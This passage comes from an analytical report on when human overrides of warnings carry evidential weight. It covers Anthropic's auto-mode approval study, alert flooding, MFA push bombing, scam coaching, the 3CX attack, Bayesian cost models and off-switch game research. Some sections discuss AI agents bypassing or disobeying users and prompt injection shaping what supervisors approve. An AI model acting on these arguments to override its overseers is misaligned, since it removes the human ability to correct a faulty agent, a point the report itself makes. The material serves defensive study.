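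The largest test of whether people read approval prompts comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), which explains a change to the company's programming agent. In auto mode, an automated check reviews each action and blocks those it classifies as too risky, so the user no longer has to approve every one. Anthropic wanted to know whether this was at least as safe as asking people.

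It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the purpose and knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never actually ran.

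The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports that the check alone blocked 800 and the testers alone blocked 6, which leaves 137 that both blocked.

| | Automated check blocked | Automated check allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the check allowed, so using both would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

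The share of dangerous commands that testers blocked also fell during a session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed the same. Alert fatigue would produce this pattern, but fatigue during the session can't explain why testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even near the start. They may have brought a habit of approving prompts from other software, or failed to recognise the commands as dangerous.

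The testers may also have had little reason to care. They were not working on their own projects, so they would have lost nothing if a file were destroyed, and rational neglect predicts that people with nothing to lose will click through. Developers protecting their own work might do better. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which could have made them more careful than usual.

Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the automated check would have blocked in this experiment, and a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The company sells the product that contains the check, and it published the result to support making the check the default. An independent repeat on people's real projects would be more useful than another test of the same design, though none of this makes the 13.6% wrong.

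Anthropic examined real work sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, and used an AI model to grade the harm in each. Among sessions in which people approved actions by hand, 6.3% contained a severe harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Anthropic did not assign users to the two groups at random, so the groups may have differed in their work or their caution.

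### Why people reject plans but approve commands

In ordinary use, Claude Code's users reject only 3% of permission prompts. But they reject 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval before starting, so they evidently don't approve everything it proposes.

Users are likely to have an opinion about a plan, since it usually covers a whole piece of work, and rejecting a bad one saves time later. A permission prompt may concern one obscure command out of hundreds, and rejecting it mostly delays the work. The contrast suggests that people pay more attention when they are asked fewer questions and more depends on each answer, as rational neglect would predict.

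A higher rejection rate for plans doesn't show that users would catch more attacks by reviewing them. Users can reject a plan because they want a different design, and Anthropic says that most permission prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, so approving 97% of them might be close to right. A fairer test would plant the same dangerous step in plans and in permission prompts and count how often people stopped it. Even careful review of a plan can't catch a harmful command that the agent adds later, after reading a malicious web page halfway through its work.

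### Flooding analysts with false alarms

An attacker can exploit either mechanism without persuading anyone of anything. The simplest way is to increase the number of false alarms.

Suppose a security team receives 200 alerts a day, one of them real, and has time to examine them all. An attacker then triggers 4,800 more. If the alerts look alike and the team can still examine only 200, its chance of examining the real one falls from 100% to 4%. The flood also makes ignoring alerts more reasonable, because only 1 in 5,000 is now real, compared with 1 in 200 before. In the earlier example, that rate was low enough that examining an alert was not worthwhile. An analyst who then closes alerts in bulk is overriding them out of habit, and the attacker has caused this without changing the analyst's opinion of any single alert.

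Huang and Zhu (2021), in *RADAMS*, call this an informational denial-of-service attack and model it mathematically for industrial control systems. In their example, an attacker repeatedly enters the wrong password for a database while slowly changing the temperature of a nuclear reactor. The failed logins generate so many alerts that operators pay too little attention to the temperature alert. The model treats feints and real attacks as a random sequence and includes the operators' expertise, stress and efficiency.

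The proposed defence makes some categories of alert less noticeable so that operators can finish examining the others. Software uses the results of the operators' inspections to learn which categories to play down. In simulations, this reduced the risk from such attacks by up to 20% compared with the default approach. The gain is modest, and it is uncertain how far it would carry over to real operators. An attacker who learns which category is played down could also hide an attack there.

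Flooding uses up the attacker's resources too, and in the simulations, attackers didn't have enough to sustain the most destructive attacks. A sudden burst of alerts can also reveal an attack if the system treats the burst as a single event instead of just passing on thousands of separate alerts.

### Sending login prompts until someone accepts

A similar attack targets ordinary users. Many organisations protect accounts with multifactor authentication (MFA), which requires a second proof of identity after the password, often a tap on an "approve" button in a message on the user's phone. *Implementing Number Matching in MFA Applications* (2022), a fact sheet from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, describes an attack called MFA fatigue or push bombing, in which an attacker bombards a user with these messages. The user may eventually accept one out of annoyance or confusion, according to SecurityWeek's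 report on the guidance. Accepting it amounts to overriding a flag, as does approving an agent's permission prompt.

Repetition alone gives the attacker good odds. If a person accepts an unexpected prompt by mistake with probability q, the chance that they accept at least one of n prompts is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If a person has a 1% chance of mistakenly accepting each prompt, the chance of at least one mistake is about 40% after 50 prompts and 63% after 100. Real people will not be this consistent. Some will grow suspicious and change their password, while others will tire and become more likely to accept.

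A system that acts on the first "yes" discards the refusals before it. If someone has rejected 40 login requests in an hour and then accepts the next, the refusals are strong evidence that they did not start the logins. *Number Matching in Multifactor Authentication* (2023), guidance from the Western Australian government's security operations centre (WA SOC), explains that the prompt appears only after someone has entered the correct password, so a rejected request could also mean that the password has been stolen.

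The usual defense is number matching, in which the login screen displays a number that the user must type into the app on their phone. If an attacker starts the login, the number appears on the attacker's screen, where the user cannot see it, so pressing a button by reflex no longer lets the attacker in.

CISA (2022) recommends number matching only as an interim measure for organisations that cannot yet adopt phishing-resistant authentication, such as a security key that works only with the genuine website. Number matching stops habitual approvals but still leaves people open to phishing. An attacker can get in by phoning the user, pretending to be from the IT department and reading out the number.

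### What a habitual override is worth as evidence

An override is informative to the extent that people respond differently to harmful and harmless events. Someone acting by habit responds the same way to both. In Anthropic's experiment, testers approved about 95% of the dangerous commands that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while ordinary users approve 97% of all prompts, nearly all of them presumably harmless. The comparison is rough because the two groups are different. But if one person approved dangerous and safe commands at these rates, their approval would be almost no evidence that a command was safe.

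The more flags a person has seen recently, the less weight a system should therefore give to their next override. The carry-over experiments suggest counting every similar-looking message the person has had to dismiss, including routine ones, where the system can see them. The weight should partly recover after a day without prompts, as attention did in the brain scans. It is harder to say how steeply the weight should fall, because Anthropic's figures of 17% and 5% give only two points on the curve, for one kind of prompt.

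The system can give a habitual override less weight without treating it as suspicious, since most flags are false and most habitual overrides are therefore correct. It should keep roughly the estimate of danger it had before the person clicked, and act on that. Asking the person to confirm again would add another prompt to the ones they have already stopped reading.

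## How do attackers get a real user to override a warning?

Floods of alerts and repeated login prompts work on people who have stopped reading warnings. If someone does read the warning, the attacker has to give them a reason to disregard it. In payment fraud, attackers often do this by coaching the victim over the phone.

### How coaching works

The attacker starts with a story in which paying is the safe or responsible thing to do. The Singapore Police Force's *Mid-Year Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2026* describes the usual version of one such scam, which cost victims there an average of S$66,643 each in the first half of the year. Someone claiming to work for a bank, phone company or insurer calls about a suspicious card payment or an unpaid bill. When the victim denies knowing about it, the caller passes them to a supposed government official, who accuses them of money laundering and tells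 them to move their money to a "safety account". The handover makes the story more convincing because two people who seem to be from different organisations now agree.

The attacker then prepares the victim for the bank's warning. Koury (2023) reported in *Bank of America imposters renew Zelle scam, telling victims 'ignore fraud warnings'* that callers posing as bank staff told customers to expect a fraud alert and ignore it. A caller can also explain the alert away, for example by saying that the bank's computer has no record of the investigation.

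Bank staff may ask questions, so the attacker also tells the customer how to answer. In one customer's account, published by the American bank Chase, the caller told her that someone at her local branch might be involved in the fraud, so she should go to a different one and not tell the staff why she was making the transfer. She did so, and handed the form to the teller.

This story makes hiding the truth from the bank seem honest, because the customer thinks she is protecting an investigation into a possible thief at the branch. Betty, the customer with the fake builder, had heard a similar story. Such a customer believes she is on the staff's side even as they question her.

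Finally, the attacker tries to keep the victim from thinking it over or talking to anyone else. AARP, an American organisation for older people, reports that a caller gave his victim, Hubelbank, a 5 p.m. deadline. She later described feeling "like I was hijacked". According to Help Net Security's *Google slows Android sideloading to trip up scammers*, scammers often stay on the line while they guide people past security warnings, so that the victim has no chance to pause or seek help.

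AARP says no real official will tell you to lie to your bank, and Chase says no real bank will ask you to move money to fix a fraud. Both rules are useful because customers can apply them without judging whether the caller sounds convincing.

### Why a predicted warning can make the caller more believable

A warning that appears exactly as the caller said it would can look like proof that the caller knows the bank's systems. Suppose a customer thinks there is a 50% chance that the caller really works for the bank. She assumes that a real employee would predict the warning correctly 90% of the time, and an impostor only 10% of the time. When the warning appears, Bayes' theorem gives her a new estimate:

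P(genuine | correct prediction) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 90%

Her arithmetic is right, but her assumption about impostors is wrong. A fraudster can learn what the warning looks like by opening an account at the same bank or asking an earlier victim. If an impostor would also be right 90% of the time, her estimate should stay at 50%:

P(genuine | correct prediction) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 50%

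The user's trust in the caller should fall, because the caller told her to ignore the warning, which a genuine employee has no reason to do. Koury reported the tactic but did not measure its effect on trust, so this is a plausible explanation of why it works rather than an experimental finding.

A bank could tell its customers in advance that anyone who predicts a fraud warning and asks them to ignore it is a criminal. The prediction would then give customers a reason to distrust the caller. An attacker who knew about this advice might stop predicting the warning, but the customer would then see it without having been told to expect it.

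### How many transfers victims make themselves

Singapore police record whether the victim made the transfer or someone else took the money. According to The Star's *Singapore passes bill that lets police control bank accounts*, 86% of scams reported in early 2024 involved mostly "self-effected transfers", meaning that victims sent or withdrew the money themselves. The share has since fallen and partly recovered.

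| First half of | Reported scams | Share with self-effected transfers | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 26,563 | 86% | 22,800 |
| 2025 | 19,644 | 78.8% | 15,500 |
| 2026 | 16,821 | 80.8% | 13,600 |

The number of such scams fell by about 12% between 2025 and 2026, but their share rose because other scams fell faster. The police say that in most cases scammers manipulated the victim into paying and did not gain control of the victim's account.

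Britain's figures look different because they include millions of small card frauds. Transfers that criminals tricked people into authorising made up only 6% of the fraud cases that UK Finance counted in 2025, but 45% of the money lost. Losses from these transfers rose by 19% to £576.4 million, while losses from unauthorised fraud fell by 5%.

Neither country's figures show how often people override warnings. Many of these payments probably raised no flag. UK Finance also counts only cases where someone lost money, which leaves out customers who read a warning and stopped. A warning could therefore seem useless in these statistics even if it prevented most of the frauds it was shown for.

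Many victims had no coach on the phone either. In Singapore, the most common scam was the fake online sale, most often of Pokémon cards, and the average loss was S$2,160. In Britain, victims lost £55.5 million to criminals posing as the police or a bank, which was less than 10% of losses from authorised transfers and the lowest figure since at least 2020. Losses to investment scams reached a record £221.5 million. UK Finance records a loss only once someone has confirmed the fraud, so some of those scams began years earlier.

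Investment scams are also harder to interrupt with a warning. UK Finance says that people who believe in the investment are likely to go ahead "regardless of warnings". The victim may have what looks like good evidence for that belief. Singapore's police describe chat groups in which a "mentor" offers stock tips while other scammers pose as satisfied members. Fake trading apps, some from official app stores, display profits that do not exist. Some victims receive small payouts at first. A person who has seen their investment appear to grow and withdrawn part of it has more reason to be confident than someone who has only spoken to a stranger on the phone.

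These scams can also mislead the bank's software. UK Finance notes that they often start with small payments that don't look unusual, which makes the larger ones that follow harder to detect. By then, the "investment firm" is an established payee in the customer's payment history.

### Lures that ask people to switch off protection or run a fix

Attackers can also ask for things other than money. Help Net Security describes callers who push people to disable their phone's protections so they can install a malicious app. Singapore's police report that the country's cybersecurity agency analysed two malicious Android apps from a 2026 campaign that impersonated a local business. The agency concluded that the attackers had probably bought a ready-made kit and modified it slightly.

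Switching off protection does more damage than overriding a single flag. The bank can still flag a customer's next payment after the customer confirms a suspicious one, but a phone owner who turns off app scanning may get no later warning that something has gone wrong.

In another lure, known as ClickFix, a message or web page reports a fault and offers the user a "fix" that, when followed, makes the computer download malware. Google Cloud describes an incident investigated by its security firm, Mandiant, in which someone infected a Mac by running a set of "troubleshooting" commands. Most of the commands were related to the computer's sound, but one was harmful.

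As with an authorised payment, the computer's owner gives the instruction, so the attacker doesn't have to break in. A system that treats the owner's instructions as trustworthy will carry it out. An owner who believes the pretext that the computer is faulty also expects it to behave oddly, and may mistake a security warning for another symptom of the fault.

Reading the commands would protect only users who understand them, and a user who could pick out the harmful line would probably not have needed help with the sound. Other users are safer checking where the instructions came from and whether they asked for them.

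### The 3CX update

In the earlier cases, the victims could in principle have caught the attacker by checking the story with someone else. Customers of 3CX, a maker of business phone software, faced a harder problem in March 2023. The dangerous program came from the real company, through its normal update system, with a valid digital signature. A digital signature is a cryptographic mark that lets a computer confirm who published a program and that nobody has altered it since.

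The attack began at another company, Trading Technologies, which had retired its futures trading program, X_TRADER, in April 2020. Zero Day's *Updates and Timeline for 3CX and X_Trader Hacks* reports that North Korean hackers broke into the company in 2021, added malware to the program and signed it with the company's certificate. It stayed on the company's website until August 2022, and 97 people downloaded it.

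One of them worked for 3CX. 3CX's *Mandiant identifies the source of internal network compromise* gives the findings of the investigators the company hired. The employee installed X_TRADER on a personal computer in 2022, and the malware gave the attackers control of it. Mandiant believes they then stole the employee's work password. Within two days, they were inside 3CX's network, and they eventually reached the systems used to build its Windows and Mac apps, where they could add malware before 3CX signed the apps. Huntress (2023), a security firm that examined the Windows app, found that 3CX had signed the infected version on 13 March 2023.

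TechTarget's *3CX desktop app compromised, abused in supply chain attack* reports that on 22 March, SentinelOne's security software began to flag the app because of how it behaved, and blocked it automatically. The same day, a customer asked on 3CX's forum whether anyone else was seeing the alerts, according to Goodin (2023) in *3CX knew its app was flagged as malicious but took no action*. Other customers soon reported the same warning about the same version. They decided that SentinelOne had made a mistake and created exceptions so that the app could run.

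Reports kept coming for days. On 28 March, one customer wrote that they had applied the same workaround but did not like "defaulting to trust" when attacks through suppliers were so common. A 3CX support worker then joined the discussion for the first time and advised customers to contact SentinelOne. When a customer suggested that 3CX do that itself, the support worker replied that "it's not exactly our place to comment on it".

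3CX's chief executive, Nick Galea, told The Register that the company had responded to the alerts by checking its app on VirusTotal, a website that scans files with many antivirus products. The scan found nothing wrong, so the company judged the alert a false positive, which Galea said was not unusual for internet phone apps (Vumetric, *3CX thought supply chain attack was a false positive*, 2023). A second check a few days later gave the same result.

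On 29 March, the security firm CrowdStrike (2023) reported malicious activity from 3CX's own program, "a legitimate, signed binary". The app was contacting servers the attackers controlled, and in a few cases a human attacker was entering commands on the infected computer. 3CX confirmed the problem the next day.

### Whether the customers reasoned badly

The customers had good reasons to trust the app. They had obtained it from 3CX itself, its signature was valid, and security software does raise many false alarms. 3CX's support worker later suggested, in good faith, that SentinelOne might be blocking part of the app's framework. But the signature proved only that 3CX had published the file, and could not show whether someone had tampered with it before 3CX signed it.

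Some of the other evidence was weaker than it looked. The matching reports from customers did not favour either explanation, because a faulty detector and an infected update would both cause the same version to be flagged for everyone. The clean scan did not refute the flag either. Antivirus scans are best at recognising known malware, whereas SentinelOne was reacting to what the app did when it ran, so new malware could easily pass the scan and still behave suspiciously.

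The customers' decision to create exceptions is harder to defend than their initial doubt about the alert. An exception made the security software keep ignoring the app, even though neither company had explained the warnings. Customers also had a fairly easy alternative in 3CX's web version, which 3CX recommended when it eventually told them to stop using the desktop app, and which it said did 95% of the same things. Still, disruption was a real concern. Even after Huntress concluded that the app was malicious, it chose not to cut affected computers off from the network automatically, because that might have taken its clients' phones out of service.

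Asking the supplier was a sensible check, but it failed because the supplier was also mistaken. 3CX remained partly mistaken even after it confirmed the attack. Its first alert traced the problem to a bundled software library, which TechTarget took to mean that nobody had directly breached the development systems. Mandiant later found that the attackers had been in both the Windows and Mac build systems.

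The damage seems to have been limited. Huntress sent its clients 2,783 reports of the infected file, out of about 8,000 computers running 3CX software. But 3CX said the malicious files had stayed dormant on the vast majority of systems. According to Zero Day, the attackers sent further malware to only a small group of victims, including cryptocurrency firms, and there is no evidence that they stole any cryptocurrency before the security firms exposed them. Nobody has published how many customers created exceptions, or how many of those customers the attackers went on to target.

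These were induced overrides in this report's terms, although the attackers never contacted the customers who made them. If a system had asked the customers to justify their overrides, they would have given honest and mostly accurate answers. AI agents are vulnerable to a similar problem because hostile content can shape what a person sees when asked to approve an action. *Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, 2026) lists human supervisors' understanding among attackers' targets.

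### What attackers find harder to control

A coach controls the story and often the victim's answers, but usually has less control over records that someone else keeps. The Chase customer felt uneasy when she got home and called the number on the back of her card. An employee looked up the account she had paid and told her it wasn't in her name. That disproved the story, but the money was already gone. The bank could have checked the same record before making the transfer, without relying on anything she said.

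Some newer measures depend on this kind of record. UK Finance describes Scams Signal, through which mobile networks send banks information in real time. The network's data stays the same even if a coached customer denies being on the phone. In Singapore, major banks have begun sending an app notification whenever they call a customer, so a call without one is suspect. Both measures have gaps, because people impersonating officials in Singapore often use WhatsApp as well as ordinary calls, and a caller could invent a reason for the missing notification.

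A delay usually makes it harder for a scammer who is coaching a victim to keep them frightened and away from other people. This is why Google's new process for installing unverified Android apps includes a one-day wait. A delay should help less against an investment scam, because the victim may keep believing in it for years. Attackers can also plan for delays. The malware in the 3CX app waited seven days before contacting its operators, which Huntress thought might explain why some users had noticed nothing wrong.

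A second person can help if they notice something the victim has not. Britain's Banking Protocol trains branch staff to spot signs of fraud and call the police. In April 2025, two vulnerable customers who had paid a roofing company £16,000 returned to their branch because the company wanted another £15,000. The roofers had followed them in a van and were waiting outside. A member of staff called the police, who arrested both men on suspicion of fraud. UK Finance credits the scheme with 12,034 emergency calls in 2025 and with preventing £58.8 million in losses, an average of about £4,900 per call. It does not explain how it estimates what customers would otherwise have lost.

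But the Chase customer also dealt with a second person, the teller who took her form, and the transfer still went ahead. For the Singapore victims, the scammers supplied the second person. Another opinion is most useful when it comes from someone the attacker did not choose and rests on different evidence. The 3CX forum had many opinions, but most relied on trust in the same supplier. SentinelOne's software judged the app by what it did on the computer, which a valid signature could not hide.

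## How much should an override change the system's estimate of danger?

A system cannot see why a person overrode a flag, but it can estimate how often people override flags on attacks and how often they override flags on harmless events. Dividing the first rate by the second gives the likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(override | attack) / P(override | harmless)

The ratio is easiest to use when Bayes' theorem is written with odds instead of probabilities. If 1 flagged payment in 10 is a scam, the odds of a scam are 1 to 9. An override changes them as follows:

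odds of attack after the override = odds of attack before it × likelihood ratio

If the ratio is below 1, the override should lower the system's estimate of the probability of an attack. If it is exactly 1, the estimate should not change, and if it is above 1, the estimate should rise.

### A worked example

Suppose a bank flags 1,000 payments, of which 100 are scams. Customers making legitimate payments override the flag 80% of the time, so 720 of those 900 payments go ahead. The share of victims who override depends on whether a scammer is coaching them.

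| Victims who override | Likelihood ratio | Overridden payments | Scams among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.25 | 740 | 20 (2.7%) |
| 80% | 1 | 800 | 80 (10%) |
| 95% | 1.19 | 815 | 95 (11.7%) |

If only 20% of scam victims override the flag, an override is good evidence that the payment is legitimate, and it cuts the chance of a scam from 10% to 2.7%. If coaching raises that rate to 80%, the same as for honest customers, the chance stays at 10%. At 95%, an override is slight evidence of a scam, because coached victims persist where some honest customers would give up.

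The ratio can also reach 1 when no one is coaching the person who overrides. People who click by habit or rely on false facts, such as the details on an invoice from a builder who has been hacked, override flags on attacks and harmless events alike.

To learn more, the bank needs evidence other than the override. Suppose it runs a check that 90% of honest customers pass but only 30% of coached victims do. Of the 800 customers who overrode in the second case, 648 honest customers and 24 victims pass. Scams therefore make up 3.6% of the payments that pass (24 of 672) and 44% of those that fail (56 of 128).

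The check has a likelihood ratio of 30% / 90% = 1/3. The bank can multiply this by the override's ratio only if the two pieces of evidence are independent once we know whether the payment is a scam. A customer's answer to a second question often isn't independent of her confirmation, because a coach who has prepared her to confirm has probably prepared her answer too. If all 80 coached victims gave the right answer and 90% of honest customers did, scams would make up 80 of the 728 payments that passed, or 11%.

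### What each mistake costs

Whether a 3.6% chance of a scam is acceptable depends on the costs. Let p be the chance of a scam given all the evidence, C the cost of wrongly blocking an honest payment, and L the loss from a completed scam. Allowing the payment costs p × L on average, while blocking it costs (1 − p) × C. The bank should therefore allow it only when

p < C / (C + L)

With the earlier costs of £50 for C and £1,000 for L, the threshold is 4.8%. Without coaching, the estimated danger is 2.7%, so the bank should accept the override. If coaching has raised the victims' rate to 80%, the estimate is 10% and the bank should refuse it. With the check, the bank should accept overrides from customers who pass (3.6%) and refuse the rest.

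In the coached case, allowing all 800 payments would cost £80,000 and blocking them all would cost £36,000. Using the check would cost £27,600, made up of £24,000 for the scams that pass and £3,600 for the honest customers who fail. The check is therefore worth running if it costs less than about £10.50 per customer.

Some scams involve coaching and others don't, and the bank doesn't know which kind it is facing. With these numbers, blocking every override becomes cheaper than accepting them all once about 27% of scams involve coaching, so a confirmation may not be good enough even when most scams are uncoached.

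Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, apply the same threshold to security alerts. They assume that missing an attack is ten times as bad as a false alarm, so an analyst should investigate any alert with at least a 1 in 11 (9.1%) chance of being real. In their test on a public set of network data, investigating only the alerts that one standard statistical model rated at least 50% likely to be attacks missed 23,693 attacks and produced 12,959 false alarms. Correcting the model's probabilities and lowering the threshold to 9.1% cut the misses to 2,286 and raised the false alarms to 20,396. With each miss counted as ten false alarms, the total harm fell by 83%.

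The size of that saving depends on the assumed costs, because the researchers used the same 10:1 ratio to set the threshold and to score the results. They also simulated the analysts' decisions, so the study doesn't show that real analysts would follow a 9.1% threshold when most of the resulting alerts are harmless.

### Losses that nobody can undo, and cheap delays

The loss L depends on how much the bank can recover. If it could usually get back 90% of a £1,000 payment, L would be about £100 and the threshold would rise to 33%, so the bank could accept even the coached customers' overrides. If the payment were £20,000 and the bank could recover none of it, the threshold would fall to 0.25%. To accept an override, the bank would then need evidence about 44 times as common among honest customers as among victims, but an uncoached customer's confirmation is only four times as common.

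Blocking can do lasting harm too. If refusing a payment made a customer lose the house she was buying, C might be thousands of pounds, and the bank should accept a larger risk.

A short delay adds a third option. Suppose it costs an honest customer £5 in inconvenience and gives some victims time to realise that they are dealing with a scammer. If D is the cost of the delay and s is the share of scams it stops, then

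average cost of delaying = (1 − p) × D + p × (1 − s) × L

At a 10% chance of a scam, allowing the payment costs £100 on average and blocking it costs £45. A delay that stops 75% of scams costs £29.50, the lowest of the three. If the delay stops only 25%, perhaps because the victim has believed in a fake investment for months, it costs £79.50 and the bank should block the payment. A delay can be the best choice at some level of risk only if s, the share of scams it stops, is greater than D / C, which is 10% here. The value of s has to be measured, and it will differ between kinds of scam.

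### Attackers can change the ratio

The likelihood ratio describes how customers and criminals behave at a particular time. If a bank announced that it would release any payment the customer confirmed twice, scammers would tell their victims to confirm twice. The bank's records would still show the old ratio for a while, so the bank would keep accepting overrides based on confirmations that no longer helped distinguish legitimate payments from scams.

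A small rise in the share of coached victims who pass the check can change whether the bank should accept an override. In the worked example, passing justifies accepting one only while fewer than about 40% of coached victims pass. If scammers raised that rate from 30% to 41%, it would cost the bank less to refuse everyone, including the customers who passed.

A scammer will fake the check if doing so costs less than the extra money it brings in. In the example, a coached victim confirms and passes the check 24% of the time. If a scammer could fake the check well enough for victims to pass as often as honest customers, that would rise to 72%, which is worth an extra £480 per victim on a £1,000 payment. Teaching a victim one more sentence costs almost nothing. Tampering with another company's records should cost much more, although a criminal who builds a tool for it can spread the cost over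 thousands of victims.

On a £20,000 payment, the same improvement is worth £9,600. Criminals can therefore spend the most on faking evidence for the payments where the bank needs the strongest evidence. The bank should base its decision on the ratio it expects after scammers have learned the rule, which may be much closer to 1 than the ratio in its records.

### When an analyst closes an alert

Closing a security alert is also an override, and analysts make mistakes even when nobody is manipulating them. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi, 2026) simulated a system in which 2% of events were attacks. Its detectors flagged 98.4% of the attacks and 14.3% of the harmless events. Analysts reviewed some of the alerts, and software acted on the rest. The researchers assumed that analysts would wrongly dismiss 10% of the real attacks they reviewed and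 correctly dismiss 95% of the false alarms.

| Alerts reviewed | Attacks acted on | Harmless events acted on |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 97.1% | 12.6% |
| 25% | 95.9% | 10.9% |
| 100% | 88.5% | 0.7% |

Having analysts review more alerts reduced false alarms but also let more attacks through. In this model, analysts can remove alerts but not add them, so more review can only lower detection.

Reviewing every alert may still be the right choice. Analysts dismiss 10% of real attacks and 95% of false alarms, so a dismissal has a likelihood ratio of about 0.11 and is strong evidence that the alert was false. Because attacks are rare, more review prevents about 68 false alarms for each extra attack it misses. Leaving aside the analysts' pay, the extra review is worthwhile if a missed attack costs less than 68 times as much as a false alarm.

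Aljumaily and colleagues recommend an intermediate amount of review, but their equations do not support this. Both rates change linearly as review increases, so with fixed costs the cheapest policy is to review either everything or nothing. An intermediate amount would make sense if analysts focused on the alerts where their judgement helps most, but the simulation picked alerts at random. It also kept analysts' accuracy constant however many alerts they saw, which is optimistic given evidence on alert fatigue.

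### Asking for more evidence before dismissing an alert

If missing an attack does more harm than passing on a false alarm, a system should require stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to pass it on. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, found that AI agents often don't work this way. They gave five common agent designs 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from attacks. Each agent could search the logs before deciding whether to dismiss an alert or escalate it to an analyst. Every design dismissed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts.

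The agents often closed alerts after their searches found nothing. Across the five designs, this happened in 211 of 1,125 investigations of attacks (18.8%) and 937 of 5,110 investigations of harmless alerts (18.3%). The likelihood ratio was therefore about 1, so a fruitless search was no reason to close an alert.

The researchers then built a system called AIDA, which needs concrete evidence of an attack to escalate an alert. To dismiss one, it needs either positive evidence of a harmless explanation or an investigation thorough enough to justify closing the case. AIDA made an average of 4.79 searches before dismissing an alert and 2.27 before escalating one. It missed only 3.1% of attack alerts. It escalated 18.4% of all alerts, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the other designs, but only 12 of the 230 alerts it escalated were harmless.

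The stricter standard for dismissals may not explain the improvement in detection. AIDA also divides the work among several agents, and the one that makes the final decision changed 31 of the proposed verdicts, each time from escalation to dismissal, so it never caught an attack that the investigating agent had proposed to dismiss. The improvement must have come earlier, perhaps because AIDA tells the investigating agent to treat an empty search as a gap in the evidence.

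The test also contained far more attacks than most security teams see. AIDA escalated 1.2% of the harmless alerts. At the supercomputing centre with 24,000 alerts a day, the same rate would give analysts about 280 false alarms daily.

### The off-switch game

AI safety researchers study the more general question of when a machine should let a person overrule it. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this as a game between a robot and a human. The robot is considering an action but does not know whether the human would want it. It can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to approve it or press the off switch.

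Suppose a robot's proposed action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the human and a 40% chance of being worth −10, while switching off is worth 0. Acting immediately is worth +2 on average. If the human always knows whether the action is good, waiting for her decision is worth +6 on average, because she will stop the action whenever it is harmful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a fully rational human is never worse than acting immediately or switching off, and that it is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action would help or harm.

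Now suppose that she makes the wrong choice with probability e. The value of waiting becomes

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

If she is wrong 10% of the time, waiting is worth +5. At 40%, it is worth +2, the same as acting immediately. If an attacker could make her approve every harmful action and stop every good one, waiting would be worth −4, compared with +2 for acting immediately. The paper reaches a similar result using a more realistic pattern of errors, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If the human generally becomes more likely to approve an action as it gets worse, waiting cannot be the best choice. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any pattern of human error.

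The game contains no attacker. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) adds a hostile machine and lets the defending machine ask a human for guidance. But the human follows a fixed strategy, so the hostile machine cannot manipulate her. A model of coaching would need to let the attacker choose e, with a penalty deducted from its payoff. Dable-Heath and colleagues also found that in one game between two machines, a machine sometimes became more inclined to accept human supervision as the human became less rational. The simple link between human reliability and machine deference may therefore not hold when several machines interact.

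### When each side knows something the other does not

The original game also assumes that the human knows everything the robot does. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In its example, a user asks an AI to delete some files. Only the user knows whether the computer runs an old or a new operating system, and only the AI knows which one its code suits. Running code that matches the system is worth +3 if both are old and +5 if both are new. New code crashes the old system (−5), and old code fails harmlessly on the new one (−1).

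If all four combinations are equally likely and the AI always asks permission, the best average result is +1. The average rises to +1.75 if the AI runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, so the AI does better by sometimes bypassing a perfectly rational user. But if either side shared its information with the other, they could run the code only when it matched and average +2. Garber and colleagues prove that if one side can communicate everything it has observed, the other can safely make the decision alone.

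This result favours asking people what fact led them to override a flag, since a click alone conveys little. But it assumes that both sides have the same goal and that what they observe is genuine. A deceived customer would pass on false information in good faith.

### Why a system should doubt its own model

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, study a robot that uses a series of orders to work out what the human wants. They prove that following every order is the best policy only if the human never makes mistakes. Otherwise, a robot that acts on its best estimate of what the human wants will do better on average. The less reliable the human is, the more the robot eventually gains by disobeying, but the longer it takes to learn from her orders.

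The proof assumes that the robot has an accurate model of the human. In simulations, when the model left out things the human cared about, the robot disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that followed every order. Adding irrelevant considerations to the model made the robot more obedient and did much less damage. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend that robots err on the side of obedience for now. They also suggest that the robot obey its first few orders and check how often those orders fit its model. If they often don't, the model is probably missing something and the robot should keep obeying.

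Flagging systems nearly always lack relevant facts, as the university's security assistant did when it treated students' tunnels as suspicious. If many overrides seem inexplicable, the designers should first look for something the system has left out. But the human in this model makes random mistakes, which partly cancel out over many orders, while a coached victim's mistakes all send money to the scammer. A bank that obeyed her first few orders could lose all the money.

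### An excuse to disobey

These arguments give a system grounds for disregarding its user, but people need to be able to overrule an AI agent because its goals or beliefs may be wrong. If the agent may disregard anyone it judges to be manipulated, a faulty agent can disregard the person trying to correct it.

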